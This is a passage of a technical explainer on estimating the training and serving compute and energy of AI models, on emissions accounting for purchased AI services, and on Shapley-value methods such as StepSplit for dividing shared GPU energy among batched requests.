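Developers seldom reveal enough to check an outside estimate. The clearest cases involve Anthropic, and most of the known errors were too high.

In an early 2025 article, the writer Ethan Mollick apparently treated Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a model trained with about 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic then told him that the model was below that scale and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, according to Mollick's correction, which Willison quotes. Epoch AI used the cost to estimate training compute at 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶. If Epoch AI's central estimate is right, the original figure was about three times too high.

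Epoch AI's own score-based estimate for the previous model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is more plausible. It was 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost about $51 million on H100s at $2 per hour, with 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that training cost "a few $10M's". The calculated cost is at the high end of that, but the assumed price and utilisation could easily account for the difference.

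A larger possible error came to light in December 2026, when Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on LessWrong, had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ for the initial training of the Opus 4 series. In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Nesov cut the guess to about a quarter of that, roughly halving it by assuming fewer chips and halving it again by assuming that Anthropic trained with 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit. Anthropic didn't name the models below 10²⁶, so the original guess isn't certain to be wrong, but if they include Opus 4 models, it was at least three times too high.

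## Estimating serving compute from token counts and hardware benchmarks

Serving a model usually leaves a clearer record than training it, because providers count tokens to bill for them. An analyst can estimate serving compute from a token count by calculating the arithmetic each token requires. Alternatively, the analyst can use a benchmark of similar chips that measures tokens processed per second or energy used per token.

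### Counting the arithmetic

Serving needs only the forward pass, so it takes about two FLOP per active parameter per token, compared with six in training. Attention adds a second term that grows with the context length. For ordinary attention, the total is:

FLOP per token ≈ 2 · (active parameters) + 4 · layers · width · context length

The second term follows the method in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, which counts one multiplication and one addition per dimension, per token of context, in each of attention's two main calculations.

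Suppose a model has 40 billion active parameters and processes one trillion tokens a day. Without the context term, it performs 2 × 40 × 10⁹ × 10¹² = 8 × 10²² FLOP a day, or 2.9 × 10²⁵ a year. This is nearly three times the EU's threshold for training compute, although that threshold doesn't apply to serving.

At 10% utilisation on H100s with 16-bit numbers, the model would need about 225,000 H100-hours a day, or 9,400 chips running around the clock. At 30%, it would need about 75,000 H100-hours, or 3,100 chips.

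These figures are too low because they leave out the context term. If the model had 60 layers and a width of 8,192, a context of 8,000 tokens would add about 20% to the arithmetic, and a context of 128,000 tokens would quadruple it. Some models need even more arithmetic. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, stores its results for earlier tokens in compressed form, which reduces memory traffic, but Epoch AI estimates that this roughly triples the arithmetic for attention during decode.

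### Why utilisation depends on batch size

Analysts often have to guess the utilisation, but it is possible to predict it from the hardware. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, did this for Epoch AI. In the simplest case, one GPU serves a model that uses all its parameters on every token, and the context is short:

GPU-seconds per token = the larger of (p · N) ÷ (b · B) and 2N ÷ C

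N is the number of parameters, p is the number of bytes per parameter, and b is the number of requests in the batch. B is the chip's memory bandwidth in bytes per second, and C is its peak throughput. The first expression is the time needed to read the parameters, which the whole batch shares. The second is the time needed for the arithmetic.

The two times are equal when b = p · C ÷ 2B. For a model with 16-bit parameters on an H100, which has a bandwidth of 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second, that is about 295 requests. With smaller batches the chip spends part of its time waiting for memory, so utilisation is at most about 10% with 30 requests and about 30% with 90. The same model on the same type of chip could therefore have either utilisation in the example above, depending on how many people were using it.

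Mixture-of-experts models need larger batches than dense models because different requests use different experts. DeepSeek V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, but Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) notes that a large batch may require the system to read nearly all 671 billion. By Erdil's formula, the batch would then have to be about 18 times as large as a dense model's for the arithmetic to take as long as reading the parameters.

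Erdil added communication delays between GPUs and compared the results with the speeds and prices of commercial services running Meta's Llama 3 models. The fastest services on Nvidia chips ran within about a factor of two of the predicted maximum speed, and their prices appeared to be less than twice the cost of renting the GPUs.

This is encouraging but limited evidence, because it covers two models, the fastest service for both came from one company, and prices include an unknown profit or loss. Prices still set an upper limit on the compute if the company isn't selling at a loss. The price for Llama 3 70B was about 90 cents per million tokens, which would pay for 0.45 GPU-hours at $2 per hour. Processing a million tokens in that time on an H100 would require a utilisation of at least 9%.

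Epoch AI's newer 2026 model treats prefill and decode separately. Prefill is limited by arithmetic and decode by memory, so operators can save time by running one request's prefill during another's decode. Epoch AI calibrated the model on 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, in which the chips achieved about 65% of their peak throughput when arithmetic was the limit and 30% of their peak bandwidth when memory was. These corrections lowered the predicted speed of a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 GPUs from over 600,000 output tokens per second to 400,000.

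That prediction is for requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. At this rate, a trillion tokens of input and output would take about 5,600 GPU-hours, compared with at least 75,000 for the hypothetical model. Most of the difference comes from newer chips that do much of the arithmetic with 4-bit numbers, and little of it comes from Kimi's slightly smaller number of active parameters.

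### Measuring throughput and energy

A benchmark avoids the need to guess the utilisation, because the measured speed already reflects it:

Accelerator-hours = tokens ÷ (tokens per second per accelerator × 3,600)

If the benchmark measures energy instead, multiplying the tokens by the joules per token gives the chips' electricity use. The ML.ENERGY benchmark, from the University of Michigan, provides joules per token for open models. It runs each model on realistic requests with vLLM, a widely used serving program, and reads the energy use reported by the GPUs (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark*). It sends all the requests at once but uses only the measurements taken while the batch is full, to imitate a busy service.

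Dividing the energy used in that period by the number of output tokens gives joules per token. Multiplying this by the average number of output tokens per response gives joules per response. Both figures are averages, and estimating the energy used by one request in a batch is a separate problem.

The benchmark measures only the GPUs, which account for 50% to 70% of the power capacity of a data centre running AI services. Even so, it is much better than the common shortcut of multiplying GPU-hours by the chip's rated power. Chung and colleagues found that this shortcut overstated energy use by up to 4.1 times, because chips rarely draw their maximum power.

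*Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers 46 models and 1,858 configurations on H100 and B200 GPUs. On average, answering difficult science questions with reasoning took 25 times as much energy per response as ordinary conversation. Qwen 3 32B, which can do both, used 2,192 joules per response for the reasoning task and 95 for conversation. Its reasoning answers were 11 times as long, and each token took about twice as much energy because long answers fill the GPU's memory and leave room for fewer requests in a batch.

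Energy use isn't proportional to the number of FLOP. A Qwen model that uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters needs about a tenth of the arithmetic per token that the 32-billion-parameter model needs, but Chung and colleagues found that the larger model used only 3.56 times as much energy per token.

These measurements need another adjustment before they can be applied to a bill, because the benchmark divides all its energy use by the number of output tokens, while a bill also counts input tokens. *Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories* (Llopis-Garcia, 2026) counts an input token as 0.30 of an output token, then divides the total by 1.339 because the benchmark figure already includes the energy for reading prompts. If 85% of the tokens are input, a trillion billed tokens become about 302 billion "effective" tokens.

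Llopis-Garcia also gives average speeds for three classes of model. An eight-GPU H100 server produces about 10,000 effective tokens per second with a mid-sized model and 2,600 with a frontier-sized one. A model that uses all of its 40 billion parameters on every token is mid-sized, but a mixture-of-experts model with 40 billion active parameters counts as frontier-sized if it has at least 200 billion in total.

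| Estimate for the hypothetical model | H100-hours a day |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic, at 30% utilisation | 75,000 |
| Arithmetic, at 10% utilisation | 225,000 |
| Benchmark, if all 40 billion parameters are always active | 67,000 |
| Benchmark, if the model has 200 billion parameters or more in total | 257,000 |

The arithmetic estimate is the same for both kinds of model, but the benchmark estimates differ by almost a factor of four. Both benchmark estimates are probably somewhat too high, because the weight of 0.30 is based on energy, and reading an input token takes relatively less time than energy. Llopis-Garcia puts the error at 28% to 44% for this mix of tokens. Correcting for it would reduce the benchmark estimates to roughly 50,000 and 190,000 H100-hours. The average for frontier-sized models is also uncertain because it comes from only three models.

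### Why a benchmark may not match a real service

An analyst who knows exactly how a model is running can predict its energy use quite accurately. *TokenJoule* (2026) describes a simulator that came within 3.4% of measured energy use, on average, in tests on single GPUs, and within 6.8% when several GPUs served one model. But it requires the model, the batch size, and the prompt and answer lengths as inputs, and outsiders rarely know all of these for a commercial service.

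Chung and colleagues measured how much some of these conditions matter:

| What changes | Comparison | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | Large batches instead of small ones | Up to 3 to 5 times lower |
| Task | Qwen 3 32B reasoning instead of chatting, each at its largest batch size | 2.1 times higher |
| Chip | B200 instead of H100, with the same limits on response speed | From 82% lower to 53% higher |
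| Number format | 8-bit instead of 16-bit, in batches of 8 to 16 | 13% to 56% higher |
| Number format | 8-bit instead of 16-bit, in batches of 65 to 256 | Up to 29% lower |
| Number of chips | OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B on two H100s instead of one | 68% lower |

Batch size explains much of this. Adding a second H100 saved energy because its memory raised the maximum batch from 64 requests to 2,048. Storing numbers in fewer bits speeds up the arithmetic but requires extra conversion steps, so it can waste energy when the batch is too small to keep the chip busy.

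Operators can't always use large batches, because larger batches make each user wait longer for the next token. ML.ENERGY's most efficient configurations may therefore be too slow for some products, and a real service won't always have a full batch. Llopis-Garcia uses the most efficient configuration that produces at least 20 tokens per second for each user. For mid-sized models, the average of all configurations that meet this minimum speed uses 2.9 times as much energy as the most efficient one.

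Throughput estimates depend heavily on prompt length. Epoch AI estimated that the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens per second running Kimi K2.6, depending mostly on whether a typical prompt has 128,000 tokens or 8,000.

Services also save work by caching prompts, storing the results of prefill and reusing them when a later request begins with the same text. This is common in coding tools, which send the whole session again with every request. In Llopis-Garcia's example, a coding request has 84,600 input tokens, 91% of them cached, and only 400 output tokens. If a cached token counts as 0.05 of an output token, the request amounts to about 4,900 effective tokens. Applying the benchmark figure to all 85,000 billed tokens would overstate the energy by a factor of about 17. The 0.05 is a guess between two rough limits, because nobody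 has published a measurement of the energy needed to read a cached token.

A benchmark can also go out of date when only the software changes. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that studies AI hardware, tests the speed of open models on real chips. Its page *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* warns that the best configuration may change between visits, because developers continuously update the serving software. The firm also tracked DeepSeek V4's performance over the first 43 days after the model's release and attributes the improvement to thousands of hours of engineering work.

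Token counts can also mislead. Each model family divides text into tokens differently, so the same document may be 1,000 tokens for one model and 1,300 for another. Models also differ in the length of their answers. In 2025, Chung and colleagues found that answers from Mistral Large were on average 36% longer than those from Mixtral 8×7B, another model from the same company. Comparing two models by energy per token would miss both differences.

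Reasoning models also generate text that the user never sees. Token-based bills normally include this hidden text, but message counts don't reflect it. When only message counts are available, Llopis-Garcia assumes that a response with reasoning has 25 times as many output tokens as one without. The true ratio could be anywhere from 10 to 50, because no provider publishes it.

### Checking the estimates against providers' own figures

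DeepSeek has published the most useful data for checking these methods, because it reported both token counts and machine time for the same day. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reports that DeepSeek served its V3 and R1 models on an average of 226.75 servers over 24 hours in February 2025. Each server had eight H800 GPUs, for a total of about 43,500 GPU-hours. The models processed 608 billion input tokens, of which 342 billion were cached, and generated 168 billion output tokens.

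Excluding cached tokens, the models processed 434 billion tokens. At two FLOP per token for each of the 37 billion active parameters, that is 3.2 × 10²² FLOP, which implies a utilisation of about 21% of the chips' 16-bit peak. This falls between the 10% and 30% in the hypothetical example. Counting cached tokens as ordinary ones would give an implied utilisation of 37%. Attention would raise the true figure, since the average output token had a context of almost 5,000 tokens.

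The same data can test a throughput benchmark. The developers of SGLang, an open-source serving program, ran DeepSeek's model on 12 servers with eight H100s each. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism on 96 H100* (2025) reports that each server processed 52,300 input tokens or 22,300 output tokens per second, with prompts of 2,000 tokens. At those speeds, DeepSeek would have needed about 59 servers for its uncached input and 87 for its output. The total of 146 is 36% below the number DeepSeek used.

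DeepSeek's longer contexts and changing demand probably explain part of the difference. The service used 278 servers at its peak, and DeepSeek moved machines to research and training at night, but it would still have needed some spare capacity during the day. An analyst who ignored caching would have predicted 222 servers, which is almost exactly right only because two errors cancel out.

Other providers' published figures are harder to use. Llopis-Garcia found that no major provider publishes the energy its models use per token. Google measured 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt in its Gemini app in May 2025, of which the AI chips used 0.14. The rest went to other server parts, idle machines, and cooling and other overheads. Multiplying a chip-only benchmark by about 1.7 would therefore give the total energy for a service like Google's.

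Google gave neither the number of tokens in the median prompt nor the size of the model. For an exchange with 928 input tokens and 282 output tokens, Llopis-Garcia's method gives 0.10 watt-hours for a mid-sized model and 0.37 for a frontier-sized one. Google's figure is between the two, so it can't show whether either is correct. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours, but he didn't explain the method.

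### Four tiers for corporate emissions accounts

Companies that buy AI services may have to include them in their emissions reports, even though they never see the machines. In June 2026 Llopis-Garcia proposed a framework that chooses a method according to the data the customer has:

| Tier | What the customer has | How to calculate emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The provider's emissions figure for that customer's use | Use the provider's figure |
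| 2a | Exact token counts for each model | Multiply effective tokens by a factor for the model's class and region, then add a share of training |
| 2b | The number of messages or user accounts | Estimate the tokens, then calculate as in tier 2a |
| 1 | Only the amount spent | Multiply spending by an industry average |

One company may use several tiers, because it may have token counts for one service but only an invoice for another. No major provider yet supplies the audited, customer-specific figures that tier 3 requires. A customer that rents accelerators by the hour can apply an emissions factor directly to those hours, without estimating compute from tokens.

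The tier 2 factors start from ML.ENERGY's measurements. Llopis-Garcia multiplies the chips' energy by 1.98 to cover the rest of the server, idle machines and the building, and then by the carbon intensity of the local electricity supply. The method also includes emissions from making the servers, building the data centre and the model's final training run. For a mid-sized model using electricity of world-average carbon intensity, the result is 0.039 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent per million billed tokens.

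Companies like OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose the size of their closed models, so Llopis-Garcia assigns these models to a class mainly by their price tier. The choice of class can affect the estimate more than the measurements do. In a hypothetical example, a 200-person firm emits 8.5 kg a year through the AI services for which it has token or message counts. Moving each model up one class, where possible, raises this to 26.1 kg. Llopis-Garcia has not tested the method against the metered energy of a commercial service, and says the central estimates are more likely to be too low than too high.

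Watershed, which sells software for measuring emissions, warns that estimates for the same AI use vary widely with the counting method. Llopis-Garcia compared the mid-sized estimates with default values that Bistline and colleagues published in August 2026. The defaults gave about 6 times as much energy for a chat exchange and 26 times as much for a coding request, partly because they counted cached tokens as ordinary input.

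Spending-based factors are the simplest option, and companies commonly use them. The factor in Llopis-Garcia's comparison is 0.1181 kg per euro, an average for computer services in Austria in 2019. It covers software development and consulting as well as cloud computing, and it predates the AI boom.

Llopis-Garcia found that, for the same purchase, this spending-based factor gives an estimate 1.7 to 12.3 times the token-based one after adjusting for inflation, and 2.0 to 15.1 times without the adjustment. In the hypothetical example, the firm buys 120 million tokens of GPT-4o for €465. The estimate is 5.4 kg based on its token count and 44.7 kg based on its spending, about 8.3 times as much.

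The spending-based figure includes the provider's offices, other overheads and profit margin, which the token-based figure leaves out, so Llopis-Garcia does not treat the gap between them as a measure of error in either. The gap also depends on the price and the electricity supply. On Sweden's low-carbon grid, the spending-based figure is 10.7 to 46.7 times the token-based one, because the physical emissions are lower and the price is the same.

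Spending is a poor measure of serving compute. If a provider halved its prices, a customer's emissions estimated from spending would halve even though the chips did the same work. A company that moved from tier 1 to tier 2a could also report a large fall in emissions without changing its use of AI. To show a real trend, it would need to recalculate earlier years using the tier 2a method.

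## Dividing a shared machine's work among requests and models

A company that runs a model can measure its own machines instead of estimating from token counts and benchmarks. If a machine serves only one model, all of its time and energy count toward that model. Dividing the work among individual requests is harder, because the chips do part of it for many requests at once.

### When a model has its own machines

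Google used the simpler approach to calculate its figure of 0.24 watt-hours for the median Gemini prompt. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) listed every model behind the Gemini app, including supporting models that classify and route prompts. They matched each model to its jobs and the machines running them, then divided the machines' total energy use over at least a day by the number of prompts.

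This produces one average for each model. To find the median, Elsworth and colleagues ranked the models by energy per prompt, found the one that served the middle prompt, and reported that model's average. A one-line question and a long document are therefore assigned the same energy if they go to the same model.

Google can do this partly because nearly all of its machine-learning machines have a single owner. Schneider and Mattia (2024) report this in *Carbon accounting in the Cloud*, which describes how the company divides its data centres' electricity use. Each owner is a team, though, so a team that runs several models still has to divide its total among them.

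Matching power use to models can be difficult even on a small cluster. The Boettiger Lab, in Berkeley, California, assigns each machine's GPU power to the model it serves. One model runs across two machines, but its activity data comes from only one, so the lab has to add the other machine's power to the total. On another machine, the monitoring software links the GPU's power to an unrelated program. Where several programs share the GPUs, the lab treats the power assigned to a model as an upper bound.

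### What the requests in a batch share

A model serves a batch of requests in steps. Each step is one forward pass and reads the model's parameters once. If ten requests share a step, the read cannot be attributed to any one of them, because each would have needed it even if run alone, and removing any one would not avoid it.

Arithmetic is easier to assign because the number of operations a request needs depends on its own tokens and context, whether it runs alone or in a batch. The main exception is cached text that several requests share, which the chip processes only once.

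A shared machine's time and energy don't rise in proportion to the arithmetic it does. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches*, measured an H100 running Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. A decode step took 2.66 joules with one request and 9.15 joules with 256, so energy rose only 3.4-fold while the number of tokens rose 256-fold. The typical decode step lasted 6.70 milliseconds, and the researchers' fitted curve gives 6.68 milliseconds for a step with no tokens, so nearly all of the time went to work that the requests shared.

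An analyst can count a request's FLOP directly but needs a rule for dividing the shared part of the machine's accelerator-hours or energy.

### The Shapley value

The standard rule comes from game theory. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing what a group achieves or spends together. Imagine that the requests join the batch one at a time, and record how much energy each one adds when it joins. The amount depends on who is already there, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order of joining:

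φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The charge for request i is φᵢ, and n is the number of requests. The sum runs over every group S of the other requests, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of requests in S. The function v(S) gives the energy needed to serve only the requests in S, so the second bracket is the energy that request i adds to that group. The first bracket is the fraction of all joining orders in which exactly the requests in S come before i.

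It is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the charges add up to the total.
- Symmetry: two requests that always add the same amount pay the same.
- Null player: a request that never adds anything pays nothing.
- Additivity: if the total consists of two separate costs, dividing each one and adding the results gives the same charges as dividing the total.

Some references, such as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*, list three axioms because their definition of efficiency also covers the null player.

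In a hypothetical example, a chip uses 2 joules per step to read the parameters. Request A has a short prompt and a long answer, so it needs 10 steps and 4 joules for its own work. Request B has a long prompt and a short answer, so it needs 4 steps and 10 joules for its own work. Alone, A would use 4 + 10 × 2 = 24 joules, and B would use 10 + 4 × 2 = 18. If they start together, B's four steps coincide with A's first four, so the chip performs 10 steps in all and uses 4 + 10 + 20 = 34 joules.

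| Order of joining | Energy that A adds | Energy that B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 24 J | 10 J |
| B, then A | 16 J | 18 J |
| Average (Shapley value) | 20 J | 14 J |

A gets a larger share even though B's own work takes more energy, because A keeps the chip running for six more steps after B finishes.

### How StepSplit divides a batch

Applying the formula directly requires measuring every possible group of requests separately. That means 255 GPU runs for eight requests and about 4.3 billion for 32, and a commercial service may batch hundreds. In November 2026, Luo and colleagues published StepSplit, a method that needs only the run that served the requests.

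It depends on their finding that the energy of a step has two parts:

energy of a step = a + (own energy of each request in the step)

The shared energy, a, goes mostly to reading the parameters. On H100s it was between 0.172 and 0.212 joules per gigabyte of parameters for models from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, which is what one would expect if reading them were the main cause. A request's own energy depends on its tokens:

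own energy = c₁ · p + c₂ · p² + b · d + κ · (context length, added up over the output tokens)

For a request with p input tokens and d output tokens, the terms cover processing the prompt, attention within the prompt, generating the answer, and rereading the stored context for each new token. A test lasting 2.5 to 17.8 minutes sets the five coefficients, including a, for each combination of model and GPUs.

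With this structure, the Shapley value becomes:

charge = own energy + sum of (a ÷ m) over the request's steps

where m is the number of requests in the step. This follows from the axioms. Additivity allows each step to be treated as a separate cost. The null player axiom exempts requests that were not in the step, and symmetry and efficiency require the others to split the shared energy equally. In the hypothetical example, A pays 4 joules for its own work, 1 joule for each of the four steps it shares with B, and 2 joules for each of the six it has to itself, which again makes 20.

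Dividing the shared energy by time would give a different result. In one run, a step that processed a prompt of 7,142 tokens lasted 158 milliseconds, almost 24 times as long as a typical decode step. Two other requests in that step were each generating a single token. Splitting the shared energy by time would assign each of them about eight times the energy of a whole parameter read, although the step was long only because of the prompt.

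The formula is enough for static batching, where all the requests are ready at the start. Most services use continuous batching, where requests join and leave at any step. Removing one request can then change which steps the others run in, so what would have happened without it can't be read from the log of the actual run. StepSplit works this out by simulating the scheduler on an ordinary processor. For 128 requests from a record of real conversation traffic, ignoring this change gave an error of 17.9%. In the same series of tests, with 16 to 128 requests on one GPU, the simulation's error was at most 3.8%. It was 6.4% when two machines running a larger model shared 128 requests from that record.

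### StepSplit compared with splitting by tokens

Providers usually divide costs by tokens. Luo and colleagues tested a version that counts each output token as five input tokens, following OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices. They compared it with exact Shapley values for a batch of eight requests, served by Qwen2.5-7B on an H100:

| Request | Input tokens | Output tokens | Charge by tokens (J) | Shapley value (J) |
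|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 14 | 14.2 | 7.6 |
| 1 | 1,060 | 397 | 227.1 | 315.8 |
| 2 | 987 | 413 | 227.6 | 356.8 |
| 3 | 1,314 | 176 | 163.6 | 113.9 |
| 4 | 4,157 | 124 | 356.3 | 126.8 |
| 5 | 173 | 110 | 53.9 | 50.2 |
| 6 | 1,232 | 399 | 240.7 | 323.5 |
| 7 | 204 | 67 | 40.2 | 29.0 |

Request 4 has by far the longest prompt, and splitting the energy by tokens assigns it 356 joules, nearly three times its Shapley value of 127. The shared energy was 83.7% of the batch's total, or about 2.7 joules for each of the 413 steps. Request 4 finished after 124 steps and always ran alongside at least four other requests, so its part of the shared energy is only about 52 joules. Request 2 ran until the end and was the only request running in the last 14 steps, so its part is about 324 joules.

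Luo and colleagues measure a rule's error by adding up the absolute differences between its charges and the Shapley values, then dividing by the batch's total energy. The token rule's error for this batch is 45.4%. Each misplaced joule counts twice, as an overcharge to one request and an undercharge to another, so the rule assigned about 23% of the energy to the wrong requests.

The whole study took 529,513 GPU runs. In the main tests, which did not use prompt caching, the errors were:

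| Batching | Requests | StepSplit | Splitting by tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 8 to 256 | 0.4–4.3% | 13.4–61.3% |
| Continuous | 8 to 128 | 0.5–6.4% | 20.6–71.7% |

The tests covered seven models and three generations of Nvidia GPU, with request lengths taken from records of real services. Each error for groups of eight is an average over several kinds of traffic, so the error for a single kind can be higher. StepSplit also did better in every configuration than JCalib, a regression trained on measured Shapley values.

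For groups of 16 or more, the researchers could not measure every subset, so they estimated the Shapley values from a sample. In static batches of 64 to 256 requests, the uncertainty in those estimates was 1.4% to 4.1%, about as large as StepSplit's apparent error. StepSplit's true error in those batches could therefore be smaller, but the tests can't confirm it. The uncertainty is far too small to explain the token rule's errors.

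The size of the error from using token counts depends on the traffic. In groups of eight requests, the average error was 18.5% for a coding service and 98.7% for AI agents. In tests with prompt caching, a token rule that counted cached tokens in full had errors of 53.8% to 141.7%, compared with at most 1.1% for StepSplit. Neuralwatt, a company that bills customers for energy, uses a token rule that divides the measured energy only among requests in progress at the time. Luo and colleagues found errors of 19.9% to 36.3% for this rule and about 1% for StepSplit on the same groups.

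StepSplit needs a log of which requests were in each step. The operator has this information, but a customer with only a bill or an ordinary request log doesn't. Luo and colleagues built a tool that adds up charges while the service runs, slowing it by at most 0.3%. Its errors were 8.6% and 11.4% in two tests because it skips the scheduler simulation, so an accurate bill has to wait until after the run.

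The results also cover only the GPUs' energy, which is about three-quarters of a server's total. The researchers tested the division only on energy, not on accelerator-hours. The same approach might work for time, since they predict a step's duration from a fixed part plus terms that grow with the number of tokens.

### Who pays for idle power

A machine draws power whenever it is switched on, even when idle. Schneider and Mattia cite an estimate that this idle power makes up about 60% of an average server's energy use. In Luo and colleagues' tests, it made up 24.4% to 46.2% of the energy the GPUs used while serving requests. A meter can measure the amount, but whoever divides it has to choose which requests or models to assign it to.

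StepSplit charges requests for the idle power drawn while they run, but not for idle power drawn when there are none. JouleShare, an earlier method by Luo, Li and colleagues, subtracts idle power and charges it to nobody (*Request-Level Energy Attribution for Batched LLM Serving*, 2026). *FaasMeter* (2024), which measures the energy use of small cloud programs called functions, divides idle power evenly among them. On shared machines, Google assigns idle power according to how much capacity each user has reserved, and the rest according to use. Schneider and Mattia explain that demand for reserved capacity leads Google to install the machines.

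They illustrate this with a cluster that draws 14 megawatts during the day, 6 of them idle power. One user holds all the reservations and does 75% of the work, and another fills the gaps. Applying the other rules to the same cluster gives quite different results:

| Rule for idle power | User with reservations | Other user | Charged to nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | 6 MW | 2 MW | 6 MW |
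| Divide it evenly | 9 MW | 5 MW | 0 |
| Divide it by use | 10.5 MW | 3.5 MW | 0 |
| Divide it by reservations (Google) | 12 MW | 2 MW | 0 |

All four rows use the same measurements. Leaving out idle power may be fine for comparing two requests, but a company that reported its emissions this way would omit 6 of the 14 megawatts.

The energy used by spare machines also has to be divided among requests. Elsworth and colleagues count the machines that Google keeps ready for surges and failures, and spread their energy over all prompts. Together with other idle time, this accounts for 0.02 of the 0.24 watt-hours. Han, Kakadia and colleagues (2025), in *Fair-CO2*, propose assigning a larger share of idle power and manufacturing emissions to whoever uses the machines at the busiest times, because peak demand determines how many machines a provider needs.

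Han and colleagues' rule could shift a lot of the cost between training and serving. DeepSeek, for example, moved machines from serving to research and training at night. If daytime demand determined how many machines it needed, the rule would assign most of the fixed costs to serving. Splitting those costs in proportion to the hours each activity used would assign more of them to training.

### Average or marginal cost

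A request's average use is its share of everything the service used, while its marginal use is what the service would have saved without it. In Schneider and Mattia's example, a task uses 40% of a machine, and adding an identical task raises the machine's power draw by only about 30%. If the machine drew 100 watts before, it now draws 130, so the average use is 65 watts per task, but the second task's marginal use is 30 watts. The Shapley value is also 65 watts for each task, since the tasks are identical.

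In an emissions report, the energy assigned to each request needs to add up to the total, but the marginal amounts usually don't. In the two-request example, A adds 16 joules to B's batch and B adds 10 to A's. Assigning only those amounts would leave 8 of the 34 joules unaccounted for. For a customer deciding whether to send one more request, however, the marginal energy is the better guide, because most of the shared energy would be used anyway.

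The Boettiger Lab publishes two energy figures per token. Its "all-in" figure includes all the energy its GPUs use while a model is loaded, and its "working" figure covers only the minutes when the model processes more than five tokens per second. The lab calls the "working" figure marginal, but it includes the idle power drawn during those minutes, so it probably overstates the energy needed for one more token.

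A request's Shapley value also depends on what else is running. Luo and colleagues served the same 32 requests in a batch of 32 and in a batch of 256. In the larger batch, their shares were 29% to 86% of those in the smaller one. A customer's reported energy could therefore fall because the service became more popular. The researchers suggest that a provider could quote a fixed price in advance and use the Shapley value afterwards to settle the bill or report the energy.

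### When the parties are customers or models

The Shapley value also depends on whether the parties are requests or customers. Suppose a step contains ten requests, nine from one customer and one from another. If each request is a party, the first customer is assigned 90% of the energy used by the shared memory read. If each customer is a party, each is assigned half, because serving either one alone would have required the same read.

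Treating customers as the parties can also reward them for combining their accounts. A commenter on *understanding shapley values with venn diagrams*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example in which three people buy software for $17. Their Shapley values are $5.50 for Alice, $6.50 for Bob and $5 for Charlie. If Alice and Bob act as one buyer, they pay $9.50 together instead of $12, and Charlie pays $7.50. StepSplit avoids this by charging each request and then adding up each customer's charges, so a request's charge doesn't depend on which account it came from.

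Two separate models on one machine don't share a parameter read, because each has its own parameters. That leaves mainly idle power and spare capacity to divide, so the rule for dividing them matters even more than it does between requests. Variants of one base model can be an exception. Some serving programs keep a single copy of the base in memory and add a small set of parameters for each variant, so requests for different variants can share a read of the base.

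Programs on one machine can also slow each other down. Han and colleagues ran pairs of programs on a CPU server. In one pair, a physics simulation took 87% longer than it did alone, while a geometry program took 39% longer. Dividing the machine's cost by running time would charge the simulation for delays the geometry program caused. Han and colleagues found that ignoring such effects could make a program's share wrong by more than 30%. Two models on one GPU could affect each other similarly, but these tests don't show by how much.

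### How far the evidence extends to larger services

StepSplit's tests used models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, each running on at most four GPUs. The largest service had two machines, each with its own copy of the 72-billion-parameter model. Commercial services can be much larger. DeepSeek's, for example, runs a 671-billion-parameter model on more than 200 machines.

Shared energy makes up a smaller part of each request's total in larger batches. For conversation requests, it averaged 70.6 joules per request in batches of 16 and 5.4 joules in batches of 256, while each request's own energy stayed between about 17 and 21 joules. The shared part therefore fell from about four-fifths of the total to less than a quarter. Splitting the energy by tokens still had an error of at least 13.4% at every batch size from 16 to 256, so a busy service can't assume that larger batches will eliminate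 the error.

Mixture-of-experts models need a more complicated rule because each step reads only the experts that its tokens use. Going from one request to eight more than doubled the shared energy for Qwen3-30B-A3B, from 2.5 to 5.9 joules, but raised it by only 4% for Qwen2.5-7B, which uses all its parameters on every token. Luo and colleagues split each expert's energy among the requests that used it, which reduced the error from 1.1–6.5% to 0.7–3.6% in tests on two models. This method requires a log of the experts each request used. The researchers also fitted the coefficients to the same runs they were dividing, which is easier than predicting them in advance. They have not tested the rule on a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

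Large services may also run prefill and decode on separate chips, which Elsworth and colleagues list as one way to make serving more efficient. Luo and colleagues did not test their approach on this arrangement, but it could probably be adapted because both groups of chips still work in steps. The operator would have to calibrate each group separately and match each request's records across the two.

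## Estimating each model's share by regression

StepSplit requires a log of every step, and matching models to machines requires a record of which machine ran which model. Some analysts have neither. A company may serve several models from one pool of accelerators, move machines between them as demand changes, and record only the pool's total accelerator-hours each day and the number of tokens each model processed. Regression can sometimes estimate each model's share from these records by comparing changes in the total with changes in each model's traffic.

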